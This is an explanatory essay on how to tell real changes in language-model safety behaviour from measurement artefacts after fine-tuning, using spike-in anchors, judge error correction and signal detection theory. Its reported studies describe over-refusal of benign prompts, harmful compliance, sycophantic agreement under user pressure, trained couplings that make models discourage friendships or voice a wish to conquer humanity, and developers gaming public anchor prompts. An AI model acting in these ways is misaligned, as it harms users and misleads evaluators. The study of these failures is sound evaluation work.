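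Jakob Lovén and colleagues tested a remedy later in 2012. They counted the cells in each sample, added synthetic RNA in proportion to the cell count, and scaled the results by that RNA. According to Xu and Zhang, this revealed a two- to threefold difference in RNA per cell between high and low levels of c-Myc. The Scientist reported that three common ways of measuring gene activity had all masked the difference. One was the molecular barcoding that Lin and colleagues had used to count transcripts per cell, so the fault seems to lie in the scaling, not the machines.

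Xu and Zhang analysed Lovén's data with and without the spike-ins. When they ranked genes by the size of the change, the two analyses mostly agreed on which genes had risen but agreed far less on which had fallen, because many of the genes that seemed to fall had risen, but by less than the others. When they ranked genes with a statistical test, the two analyses shared almost no top genes.

The size of the c-Myc effect is less certain than these results suggest. In *Replication Study*, Lewis, Edwards and colleagues (2018) repeated part of the work by Lin and colleagues in the same lymphoma cell line. They grew the cells in two batches of serum, a nutrient fluid made from blood. Total RNA rose 1.43-fold in one batch and 1.14-fold in the other, where the rise was not statistically significant. They put the original increase at 1.29-fold, below the published 1.5. In the weaker batch, expression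 rose over 24 hours in 68% of active genes, compared with 96% in the original, and it also rose in many silent genes. A broad increase seems real in these cells, but its size depends on the conditions. Lewis and colleagues also note that counting cells by hand is imprecise. In Lovén's method, any error in the cell count becomes an error in the amount of spike-in.

### Why many laboratories distrust spike-ins

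Spike-ins did not become standard after 2012. *20 years of stemness* (2025) notes that laboratories still use procedures that assume equal amounts of RNA per cell. Roche and Mukherjee attribute the reluctance to use spike-ins partly to reports of technical noise and differences between batches, and add that spike-ins are impractical on some sequencing platforms.

The most detailed criticism comes from *Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples* (Risso, Ngai and colleagues, 2014), which examined a widely used set of 92 synthetic spike-in transcripts in two data sets. In the first, the spike-ins consistently received a larger share of the reads in human brain RNA than in a standard human reference. In the second, they received a larger share in treated zebrafish cells than in untreated ones. The shares also varied a great deal between samples that should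 have been alike.

A larger spike-in share in treated cells is ambiguous by itself, since a real fall in native RNA would also produce it. But Risso and colleagues then compared two untreated zebrafish samples, in which most genes should show no difference. The spike-ins behaved differently from the genes. Scaling by them roughly as Lovén's team had done would have made genes in general look more active in one sample than in the other, the kind of false shift that spike-ins are supposed to prevent. Risso and colleagues also point out that Lovén's experiment had no replicates, so nobody can tell how much its spike-ins varied by chance.

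*Assessing the reliability of spike-in normalization* (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion for single-cell sequencing. It compared two sets of spike-in RNA, found that differences in their behaviour added little to the total technical noise, and concluded that spike-ins were reliable enough for routine use. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the study checked tasks such as sorting cells into clusters, which tolerate some noise. Showing that all genes rose by 20% requires much less noise, which is harder to achieve if the spike-ins themselves respond to the treatment.

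Risso and colleagues still used controls. Their method finds patterns of technical variation across many control genes, then estimates separately how strongly each gene follows those patterns. Using a single scaling factor instead assumes that the distortion is the same for every gene as for the controls. Their method gave reasonable results even with the troublesome spike-ins, and better ones with a larger set of ordinary genes that seemed stable.

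### What an anchor needs

*RSim* (Yuan and Wang, 2023) describes the basic correction for bacteria, which divides each species' count by the spike-in species' count. It works only if every sample contains the same true amount of spike-in. If a laboratory accidentally adds 10% more spike-in to the treated samples, every native species in them will look about 9% rarer. Risso and colleagues add that the treatment must not affect the spike-ins and that technical errors must affect spike-ins and genes alike.

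Translated to language models, a good anchor has to meet three requirements:

- The evaluator knows its true status, for example that an answer is harmless.
- It goes through the same steps as the test cases, from the prompt to the final label.
- The fine-tuning does not affect it.

Evaluators have four main candidates, and none of them meets all three requirements:

| Anchor | Is its status known? | Does it test answer generation? | Does it test the judge? | Can fine-tuning affect it? |
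|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers with agreed labels | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Baseline model, run again | Only that the model is the same | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prompts expected to stay the same | Assumed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Psychometric anchor items | Assumed, then partly tested | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A judge that flags more harmless answers

The simplest thing for an anchor to catch is a change in the judge. Suppose a model gives 2,000 answers, of which 100 (5%) are harmful. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of the harmful answers) and a specificity of 97% (it correctly passes 97% of the harmless ones). The judge model then receives an update. Its sensitivity stays the same, but its specificity falls to 93%:

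| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 57 of 1,900 | 133 of 1,900 |
| All flagged answers | 147 | 223 |
| Measured harmful rate | 7.35% | 11.15% |

The measured rate rises by half even though the model's behaviour is identical. The rise is large because harmless answers outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1, so a small increase in the judge's error rate on them produces many false flags. If the judge had stayed the same and the true rate had doubled to 10%, the measured rate would have been 11.70%. An evaluator who saw only the measured rates could hardly tell a doubling of the true rate from a judge update.

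If *p* is the true rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the measured rate *m* is

m = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for screening tests. With the correct specificity for each run, it gives (0.0735 − 0.03)/0.87 = 5% before the update and (0.1115 − 0.07)/0.83 = 5% after it. If the evaluator keeps using the old specificity of 97%, the second result is 9.4%, so harm appears to have nearly doubled even after the correction.

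When a behaviour is rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity. If the updated judge's sensitivity were 80% but the evaluator assumed 90%, the corrected rate would be 4.4% instead of 5%, a much smaller error than the outdated specificity causes. A set of stored answers should therefore contain plenty of harmless ones, including borderline cases that a judge might flag by mistake.

The correction also needs many labelled answers. If the evaluator estimates the specificity of 93% from 200 harmless answers, uncertainty in that estimate alone puts a margin of about 4 points on either side of the corrected rate at 95% confidence, which is almost as large as the rate. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 3,300 harmless answers. The formula can also return a negative rate. If the measured rate is 2% and the assumed specificity is 97%, the result is −1.1%, which suggests that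 the assumed specificity is too low for these answers or that chance played a part.

### Stored answers and the baseline, measured again

The easiest way to notice that a judge has changed is to give it the same set of stored answers in every run. People first agree on the label for each answer. With 1,000 harmless answers in the set, the judge in the example would flag about 30 before the update and about 70 after it.

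Stored answers can't reveal a problem with how the model produced its answers, because nobody generates them again. If an engineer changed the length limit or the randomness setting, or left out the standing instructions that precede each prompt, the stored set would look normal. Running the baseline model again can reveal such problems. Its true rate of harmful compliance is unknown, but its weights have not changed, so any difference from the previous run beyond chance must come from the procedure. This assumes that the evaluator holds a copy of the weights, since a model behind a company's interface might change without notice. Rerunning the baseline can also show the effect of replacing the model that plays the user in simulated sessions, a change that occurred in Anthropic's audit.

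Used together, the two anchors can split an apparent change into parts. Suppose last year's report gave the baseline a harmful compliance rate of 7.35%, and this month the fine-tuned model scores 11.90%. The evaluator gives the baseline's old answers to the current judge and then has the baseline answer the prompts again:

| Answers | Judge | Measured rate | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
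| Baseline, last year | Last year's | 7.35% | |
| Baseline, last year | Current | 11.15% | 3.80 points, from the judge |
| Baseline, this month | Current | 11.40% | 0.25 points, from the settings or chance |
| Fine-tuned model, this month | Current | 11.90% | 0.50 points, from fine-tuning or chance |

A comparison with the published figure would have given an increase of 4.55 points, nine times the increase left to attribute to fine-tuning. The easiest protection is to run both models this month and mix their answers, unlabelled, before judging them. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models, those errors can't create a difference, but they shrink a real one to its true size times (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, a true increase of 5 points shows up as 4.35.

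The error rates may differ between the models, because fine-tuning changes style and a judge may react to style. Suppose the judge hasn't changed, but its specificity is 97% on the baseline's answers and 93% on the fine-tuned model's, perhaps because the fine-tuned model often opens with a dramatic paragraph about the dangers of the topic. The measured rate again rises from 7.35% to 11.15% with no additional harm. This time the stored answers and the repeated baseline both give the same results as before, so neither anchor reveals the error. Risso and colleagues found the same failure in the zebrafish cells, where the controls were not distorted in the same way as the genes.

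Fine-tuning may make answers harder to label. In the study of 138 models, the two judges agreed less often about fully trained models than about LoRA models. The lower agreement shows that at least one judge had more trouble with the fully trained models' answers, but without human labels, Cao and colleagues could not tell which judge it was or in which direction it erred. They warn readers to keep this in mind when using the absolute compliance rates, but their main comparisons hold under either judge.

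### Fresh labels for each model

People can deal with this problem by labelling a random sample of each model's current answers. The evaluator then adds the average gap between the human and judge labels to the judge's overall rate:

estimated rate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample.

Angelopoulos and colleagues developed this idea in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*. Unlike stored answers, the sample comes from the same model and run, so the evaluator needn't assume that the judge's error rates on older material still apply.

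In the example, the judge flags 11.15% of the fine-tuned model's 2,000 answers. Suppose people label a random sample of 400 and find 20 harmful answers, while the judge flagged 45 of the same 400. The human rate is 6.25 points lower than the judge's on this sample. Subtracting that gap from 11.15% gives an estimate of 4.9%, close to the true 5%.

For rare behaviours, however, this simple version can be less precise than using the human labels alone. If the judge wrongly flagged 27 of the 400 human-labelled answers and missed 2 of the 20 harmful ones, the estimated rate for the 2,000 answers has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, compared with about 1.9 points from the human labels alone. The judge adds more noise than information here because its 29 mistakes outnumber the 20 harmful answers. Later versions of the method give the judge's labels less weight when this happens.

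Using the judge to choose which answers people read usually works better. In the example, people could check all 223 flagged answers and find that 90 are harmful. They could then check 400 of the 1,777 unflagged answers and find perhaps 2 that the judge missed, which suggests about 9 among all the unflagged ones. That gives an estimate of 99 harmful answers out of 2,000, or 4.9%, with a margin of roughly half a percentage point. Labelling the same number of answers (623) at random would leave a margin of about 1.4 points.

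None of this helps if the labellers are wrong or inconsistent. Double labelling, as in XSTest, is a reasonable minimum. Labellers also shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, or they may judge the fine-tuned model by what they expect of it.

### Prompts that should not change

Another option is to include prompts on which the fine-tuning should make no difference, such as requests for a pancake recipe in a test of refusals. The fine-tuned model answers these prompts itself, so they go through every step that the test prompts do. If the judge starts marking 5% of the pancake answers as refusals, either it is mislabelling them or the model has become overcautious. Reading a few of the answers will usually show which.

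A prompt this easy can also hide a problem. Suppose a change in the judge or the settings raises the log-odds of a recorded refusal by 1 on every prompt. On 300 prompts with a refusal rate of 0.1%, the expected number of refusals rises from 0.3 to 0.8, which nobody would notice. On 300 prompts with a rate of 50%, it rises from 150 to 219. Borderline prompts are much more sensitive to such a change, but fine-tuning is also most likely to affect them, so a shift in their refusal rate may come from the treatment rather than the measurement.

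If the anchor prompts are public, a developer may also have included them, or close copies, in the fine-tuning data. The model could then give ideal answers to the anchors and worse answers to everything else.

Cao and colleagues measured something that seemed safe to treat as constant, but it moved. Alongside their probe for harmful requests, they fitted and applied a second probe in the same way to detect whether a request is longer than the median of its class. Request length has nothing to do with harm, and there is no obvious reason why training on ordinary instructions would make a model lose this information.

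At the last token of the request, the length probe kept 99% of its original separation between long and short requests (the median across models). The researchers also read the model's activity at the chat template's last token. The template is the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and its last token comes immediately before the answer. There, the length probe lost separation in every fine-tune. The table compares the shares that the two probes kept, again as medians:

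| Share of the original separation kept at the template's last token | Fine-tunes that kept refusal | Fine-tunes that weakened refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness probe | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Length probe | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Harmfulness divided by length | 1.21 | 0.66 |

The last row shows the harmfulness results scaled by length, as if length were a spike-in. The models that kept refusal would seem to separate harmful from harmless requests 21% better than before, although the separation shrank by 13%. The scaling fails because fine-tuning acts directly on this position. The model computes the first token of its answer there, and every fine-tune trains the model on answers.

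Cao and colleagues use the length probe as a comparison, and it is still valuable for that. Without it, a reader might attribute the whole drop from 1 to 0.38 to something specific to harmful requests. The length results show that much of what the model encodes at this token changes, whatever the subject. The harmfulness probe follows refusal more closely than the length probe does. In all eight models, every fine-tune that weakened refusal kept less of the harmfulness separation than every fine-tune that did not weaken it. The length probe separated the two groups completely in only two models.

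An anchor that holds on one set of prompts may also fail on another. In the fine-tunes that weakened refusal, the harmfulness probe kept its full separation at the last token of the request. When Cao and colleagues used requests from collections outside the probe's training data, the separation at that token fell to 0.84 of the original.

### Anchor items from educational testing

Exam designers have long used anchors to compare pupils who sit different versions of an exam in different years. They put some of the same questions, called *anchor items*, in both versions. If this year's pupils do better on the shared questions, they are probably stronger. If they do equally well on those but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder.

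The method fails if a shared question has become easier for another reason, such as a leak. Designers therefore test for *differential item functioning*, which occurs when people of equal ability in two groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. One common test, the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, first sorts people by total score. Suppose that among pupils who got 30 of 40 questions right, 60% of native speakers but only 40% of other pupils solved one word problem. The odds ratio is 2.25, even though all these pupils have the same total score. The procedure combines the odds ratios from all score levels, and a result far from 1 suggests that the question measures something besides mathematics, such as vocabulary.

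An evaluator could treat prompts as items and compare the baseline with the fine-tuned model. Suppose the log-odds of refusal fall by about 0.5 on most prompts but by 2 on four prompts about forged documents. The test would flag those four as unsuitable anchors, and they would also be worth examining separately. But the evaluator has only two models to compare, far fewer than the thousands of pupils available to exam designers. Sampling many answers to each prompt gives a good estimate of each model's refusal rate but doesn't add test-takers of different ability. Comparing several training runs of both the baseline and the fine-tuned model would come closer to the original method.

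Even with enough runs, the test finds only uneven changes. In the Rasch model, the simplest model of how people answer test items, the log-odds of a correct answer are the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. For refusals, this becomes

log-odds of refusal = θ − b<sub>i</sub>,

where *θ* is the model's general tendency to refuse and *b*<sub>i</sub> is how hard prompt *i* is to refuse. If *θ* falls by 1, every log-odds falls by 1. If *θ* stays the same and every *b*<sub>i</sub> rises by 1, perhaps because a new judge records fewer refusals on all prompts, every log-odds also falls by 1. No pattern in the answers can distinguish these two cases, much as the constant added to every logit leaves no trace in the probabilities. Someone has to decide that certain items did not change, and the data can't confirm that decision.

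Designers often start with all the items as anchors, remove those that behave differently from the rest, and repeat. This *purification* has the same weakness as subtracting the median change. If most of the prompts really changed, it will probably keep those as anchors and remove the stable ones.

Yuan and Wang's method for bacteria also relies on most species staying the same. It uses species whose counts rise and fall together across samples as the reference. The method was tested on a data set where researchers had added a known quantity of a foreign bacterium as a spike-in. Its results were closer to the spike-in results than those of six other methods that use no added material. But it is least reliable after a broad shift, when an anchor would be most useful.

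### No known amount of willingness

A spike-in can reveal the total in a sample because the known and unknown molecules share a conversion factor. Stored answers are similarly useful because they show how often the judge's labels are wrong. Correcting for those errors still gives only a rate, the share of answers to this prompt set that are really harmful. That rate doesn't measure an amount of caution or willingness to answer, because nobody can add a known amount of willingness to a model and see how many refusals disappear.

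Steering may not provide a reliable anchor. A researcher can add a signal of known strength to a model's internal activity, as in the "persona" experiment described earlier, and record how the answers change. But the signal's strength is known in units of internal activity, not in units of behaviour. Fine-tuning may also change how strongly the model responds to a given signal, so the reference could move with the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

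In the opening example, where refusals fell from 20% to 12% and sycophancy rose from 10% to 18%, steady anchors and fresh human labels could show that the model's behaviour changed in both cases, not just the judge's scoring. They couldn't show whether a general loss of caution caused both changes, or whether any further training would have had the same effect. To find out, the evaluator has to train other models for comparison.

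## Separating a general shift from a change in one behaviour

When the anchors hold steady, the evaluator knows that the model itself changed, but not how widely. If it refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, it may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may now refuse fewer requests of every kind. The evaluator can't tell which from harmful requests alone, and also needs *benign* prompts on similar subjects, which the model should answer.

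Psychologists face the same problem in memory tests. Someone who says "yes" to nine out of ten faces from an earlier session may have a good memory, or may say "yes" to nearly every face. Psychologists can use *signal detection theory* to tell which, by also considering the answers about unfamiliar faces. According to *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), the theory applies in any area of psychology where people must distinguish two types of stimulus. Several groups have recently applied it to language models.

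### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory treats each prompt as producing some amount of evidence of harm, and assumes that the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Harmful prompts produce more evidence on average, but the two kinds overlap. *Sensitivity* (d′) is the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread of the evidence. The *criterion* (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages, so a lower criterion means that the model refuses more readily. If H is the share of harmful prompts refused and F is the share of benign prompts refused, then

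d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal (bell-shaped) curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

In an invented example, two different fine-tunes of the same model have the same effect on harmful prompts:

| | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
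| Fine-tune A | 93 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Fine-tune B | 93 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

Fine-tune A made the model refuse more of everything, while fine-tune B made it better at telling the prompts apart. The earlier XSTest example, in which the pooled refusal rate stayed at 44%, resembles B because d′ rises from 0.72 to 2.21 while c barely changes.

A single accuracy figure can also hide the difference. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models on a test of when to call an outside tool. The models scored 65% and 64%, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most questions, including many where it shouldn't have.

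System prompts, the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation, mostly move the criterion. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models harmful and benign requests under eight kinds of system prompt. The criterion averaged 0.30 under prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 under prompts that emphasised answering, and was lower under the refusal prompts in every model. Sensitivity varied less, and in different directions across models. More explicit instructions also made the models refuse more, but did not make them reliably better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

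### Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5

Anthropic publishes enough to calculate both quantities for Claude Sonnet 5, the June 2026 model whose system card also gives figures for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. (Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5.5.) The harmful and benign prompts cover the same 16 policy areas in the same seven languages. The last two rows below follow from the published rates, if every harmless response to a harmful prompt counts as a refusal:

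| | Sonnet 4.6, no system prompt | Sonnet 5, no system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, claude.ai | Sonnet 5, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to harmful prompts | 2.29% | 3.35% | 1.71% | 0.80% |
| Refusals of benign prompts | 0.40% | 0.59% | 0.99% | 1.54% |
| d′ | 4.65 | 4.35 | 4.45 | 4.57 |
| c | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.11 | −0.12 |

Without a system prompt, both kinds of error became more common. Harmful responses rose by 1.06 percentage points and over-refusals by only 0.19, yet the log-odds of each rose by 0.39. Sensitivity fell by 0.30 and the criterion barely changed. Moving a single threshold could not have made both errors more common, whatever the shape of the distributions, because any move that increases one reduces the other.

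On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, harmful responses fell by 0.91 points while over-refusals rose by 0.55. Both changes are expected from a lower threshold for refusing. Judged by the harmful prompts alone, Sonnet 5 was less safe than Sonnet 4.6 when there was no system prompt, but safer on claude.ai. The results on benign prompts show that the improvement on claude.ai came mainly from a shift in the criterion, meaning that Sonnet 5 was readier to refuse.

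The fall in sensitivity without a system prompt has another possible explanation. Anthropic attributes the extra harmful responses mainly to conversations about illegal drugs, where advice on reducing harm sometimes went as far as specific doses. The extra over-refusals were concentrated on explosives, including questions about safety procedures and regulation. The model may therefore have become more permissive on one topic and more cautious on another. In an invented example with equal numbers of prompts on two topics, that alone lowers the pooled sensitivity:

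| | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either topic, before | 97.7% | 2.3% | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Drugs, after | 93.3% | 0.6% | 4.00 | +0.50 |
| Explosives, after | 99.4% | 6.7% | 4.00 | −0.50 |
| Both topics pooled, after | 96.3% | 3.7% | 3.59 | 0.00 |

The model still distinguishes harmful from benign prompts equally well within each topic. Rates for each policy area would show whether this happened to Sonnet 5.

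Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 are also successive models, not one model before and after a single fine-tuning, so the figures can't show which part of the training caused a change. The system prompt on claude.ai may have changed too.

### What sensitivity and criterion leave out

Both measures depend on whether safe redirections count as refusals. They do in the Sonnet calculation above, but not in the study by Gupta and Tanwisuth. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of benign ones, and after fine-tuning it redirects the user on 10% of the harmful prompts instead of refusing. If only refusals count, d′ falls from 3.29 to 2.68 and c rises by 0.30, even though the model doesn't help with any more harmful requests than before.

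The formulas also assume that the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for harmful and benign prompts. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three small models answering factual questions, using the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. The spreads were unequal in all 42 conditions, and the distributions for two of the models also departed somewhat from normal. Refusals may not behave the same way, but the result is a reason to be cautious about applying the formulas to them.

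When spreads are unequal, a change in threshold alone can look like a change in sensitivity. Suppose the evidence has an average of 0 and a spread of 1 for benign prompts, and an average of 4 and a spread of 1.5 for harmful ones. With the threshold at 2, the model refuses 90.9% of harmful prompts and 2.3% of benign ones, and the formula gives d′ = 3.33. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises the refusal rates to 97.7% and 15.9%, and d′ falls to 3.00. The small rise in Sonnet 5's sensitivity on claude.ai, from 4.45 to 4.57, could likewise be an artefact of a threshold change with unequal spreads.

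*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a check that avoids these assumptions. For each prompt set, it takes the number of requests that switched from an answer to a refusal (*a*) and the number that switched the other way (*b*), and calculates ln[(a + 0.5)/(b + 0.5)]. With 30 switches towards refusal and 10 away from it, the result is 1.07. The result should be positive for both harmful and benign prompts if fine-tuning made the model more cautious in general. If the model instead got better at telling the two apart, the result should be positive for harmful prompts and negative for benign ones. The check needs the label of every response, which published totals don't include.

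The criterion has no fixed zero either. It depends on how blatant the harmful prompts are and how suspicious the benign ones look, so the 0.34 for Sonnet 5 isn't comparable with the 0.30 from Gupta and Tanwisuth. It also depends on the system prompt, and training can change how strong that dependence is. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models were told what share of the texts were written by AI, then judged whether each one was. Before post-training (the training that turns a raw model into an assistant), the models adjusted their answers by only 6% to 51% of what the stated share would justify. Afterwards, five of the six adjusted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the justified amount. Evaluators should therefore compare the baseline and the fine-tuned model under more than one system prompt.

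### Training that moves the criterion

Fine-tuning can also move the criterion while leaving sensitivity roughly unchanged. Dong and colleagues asked models whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. A rule scored each question from −3 to +3 by how much the tool would help. The criterion was the score at which a model would answer yes half the time.

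In one experiment, researchers added a signal to the internal activity of four models that made each readier to say yes. They then trained a copy of each model, without the signal, to imitate the resulting answers. In Qwen3-8B, the criterion moved from +2.33 to −2.11, and accuracy rose from 60% to 64%. Sensitivity didn't change significantly in any of the four models, although the researchers could rule out more than a small change in only two. The criterion moved at most a fifth as far in copies trained to imitate a model with a random signal of the same size.

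Training on the correct answers instead raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 78% and changed both sensitivity and criterion. Control models trained on shuffled answers became less accurate, so the improvement depended on the answers being right. But on outside benchmarks, the controls changed about as much as the models trained on correct answers. Without the controls, readers could easily have attributed those benchmark changes to the correct answers, when any similar training produced them.

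Most of the criterion shift reversed direction when the question became "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" meant using the tool. The imitation training had largely taught the models to prefer the word "yes". The same could happen in a sycophancy test where agreeing with the user always means answering "yes", so some questions should make "no" the answer that agrees with the user.

### Less sycophancy without more refusal

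A model that is too eager to please might both flatter users and help them do harm. If so, making it less sycophantic should make it refuse more harmful requests. Wang and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on three Qwen3.5 models of different sizes.

The researchers first looked for a signal in each model's internal activity that was stronger in sycophantic answers than in independent ones. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary instruction examples while adding that signal artificially, and removed it before testing. Because the added signal already made the model more sycophantic during training, fine-tuning should have changed the weights less in that direction. The controls were ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples and fine-tuning with signals from three randomly chosen features.

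In the largest model, ordinary fine-tuning produced sycophantic answers to 345 of 400 prompts in which pleasing the user conflicted with independent judgement. Adding the signal cut that to 131, a fall of 53.5 percentage points. Refusals rose from 237 to 242 of 296 harmful requests, or 1.7 points. The contrast also holds in log-odds, which fell by 2.56 for sycophancy and rose by 0.11 for refusal. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusal also fell, by 7.1.

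At small doses in the largest model, reversing the sycophancy signal changed the sycophancy rate by 41.0 points on average, while reversing a random signal changed it by at most 15.0, so the effect on sycophancy was fairly specific. But random signals could match or exceed the gains in refusal, so even the extra 1.7 points need not have come from the lower sycophancy.

The results were different when the researchers added pressure from the user, such as a plea not to be disappointing or judgemental. For this test they used a version of the largest model trained with a dose six times as strong:

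| Refusals out of 296 harmful requests | Plain request | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 263 | 272 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 238 | 190 |
| Fine-tuning with the added signal | 254 | 268 |

(Ordinary fine-tuning gives 238 refusals here and 237 in the comparison at the lower dose.)

The added signal produced 78 more refusals under pressure than ordinary fine-tuning did, but only 16 more on plain requests. The difference of 62, or 21 points, is the gain that depends on pressure. This fits the idea that sycophancy matters most when a user appeals to the model's tendency to please.

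The pattern did not hold in the smallest model. Under pressure, the version used for the pressure test refused 52 more times than the model with ordinary fine-tuning, but on plain requests it refused 100 more times. The pressure comparison also left out the random signals, which at strong doses could reduce sycophancy in the largest model as much as the chosen signal did. Because the researchers tested refusal only on harmful requests, it is unclear whether the models became better at resisting pressure or more likely to refuse in general.

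### The same conversation for both models

In a long conversation, a model's earlier replies become part of its later input. A fine-tuned model that writes more calmly may therefore behave better later just because the conversation so far is calmer. Jhaveri and colleagues removed this difference by giving the baseline and each fine-tuned model the same conversation histories, all written by the baseline.

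The 16.3-point fall in misbehaviour after repeated rejections, mentioned earlier, comes from this test. It would be natural to conclude that the fine-tuning had taught the model to cope with rejection. But the researchers also tested histories in which the user had replied neutrally. The middle column below follows from the other two by subtraction:

| Fine-tuning, with changes in misbehaviour in percentage points | After rejections | After neutral replies | Specific to rejection |
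|---|---|---|---|
| Calm worked solutions, with error-correction exercises | −18.5 | −14.7 | −3.8 |
| Neutral worked solutions, with error-correction exercises | −16.3 | −18.3 | +2.0 |
| Calm worked solutions only | −11.7 | −14.3 | +2.6 |
| Training in a joyful character | −29.2 | −16.7 | −12.5 |
| Documents that present failure in a better light | −39.1 | −20.4 | −18.7 |

Most of the improvement was general. The part specific to rejection was distinguishable from zero only for the joyful character and the documents about failure, and both of those fine-tunes made the model worse at correcting errors. The neutral solutions also act as a control for tone, and they worked about as well as the calm ones, so the calm tone probably wasn't what reduced misbehaviour. Jhaveri and colleagues chose the comparison with neutral histories after seeing the data, and all the results come from one model,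 so the test needs repeating.

The same study shows why random controls matter. Steering the baseline towards "desperation" produced a statistically significant 4.0-point reduction in misbehaviour, but steering it in a random direction with the same strength reduced misbehaviour by 4.2 points.

### When one behaviour brings out another

Two behaviours can also rise together without any general shift if earlier training linked them. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such links deliberately by training two open models on a mixture of ordinary web text and documents about an invented character. One such character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that showed only the rubber-duck style.

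They did the same with two other characters, and compared four versions of each model:

| Training | How often the behaviour absent from the second stage appeared |
|---|---|
| Neither stage | 0% |
| Documents only | 0% |
| Question-and-answer pairs only | 0% |
| Documents, then question-and-answer pairs | 23% to 93% |

The models were trained first on documents and then only to explain science like a rubber duck. After both stages, they began urging users to let their friendships fade. Nothing would have looked wrong in a test after the documents alone, or in a test of a model given the rubber-duck training without the documents.

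Hahm and colleagues also checked whether any further fine-tuning would have had the same effect. One of the characters is an alien who studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. When they took a model trained on text about this alien and fine-tuned it to show an interest in quantum mechanics, it also expressed a wish to conquer humanity. Fine-tuning for an interest in chemistry instead produced that wish in only 10% of answers, and fine-tuning for an interest in artificial intelligence produced it in none. Across all three characters, such alternative fine-tunes produced the linked behaviour in 0% to 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% for the matching fine-tune of the same model.

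The links could also form a chain. When other documents paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, training on the rubber-duck style led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document had mentioned both that style and whisky. It is unknown whether ordinary training data creates links like these. But the experiment shows that the effect of a fine-tune can depend on the model's earlier training, so a finding that a dataset is harmless applies only to the baseline it was tested on.

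### Controls for a specific effect

To claim that one ingredient of the training changed one behaviour, an evaluator needs a *control fine-tune*, a model trained from the same baseline in the same way but without that ingredient. Comparing the fine-tuned model only with the baseline mixes the ingredient's effect with the effect of further training, which can be large. In the study of 138 harmless fine-tunes, training on ordinary instruction data from Alpaca typically raised harmful compliance by 22 points. If training on flattering answers had raised it by 25 points in the same models, the flattery would have accounted for only about 3 of those points.

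The control should match the number of examples, their format and length, and the training settings. The replacement for the ingredient depends on the claim. Shuffled answers test whether correctness matters, neutral wording tests whether tone matters, and a different target behaviour tests whether the particular target matters. A control that barely changes the model is too weak. Dong and colleagues therefore also strengthened their random signal until it disturbed the answers as much as the chosen signal did. The stronger random signal still either left the criterion in place or made the model give the same answer to everything.

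The evaluator also needs matched prompts that differ only in the feature named in the claim, such as the same request with and without pressure. If T is the rate after the fine-tune under study and C is the rate after the control fine-tune, then

specific effect = (T − C) on the target prompts − (T − C) on the matched prompts.

Suppose an evaluator suspects that flattering training data makes a model accept false claims when the user believes them. The target prompts state the user's belief, and the matched prompts ask about the same claims without it:

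| False claims accepted | Control fine-tune | Flattering data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| User states a belief | 24% | 38% | +14 points |
| No belief stated | 16% | 20% | +4 points |

The model accepts more false claims even when the user has no stated opinion, perhaps because it has become less accurate. Only the remaining 10 points depend on the user's belief.

The difference between two changes depends on the scale used to measure them, so the evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results. For the two Sonnet models without a system prompt, harmful responses rose by 0.87 points more than over-refusals did, but the two changes were equal in log-odds. An evaluator could therefore say with equal justification that the change was or was not "specific to harmful prompts".

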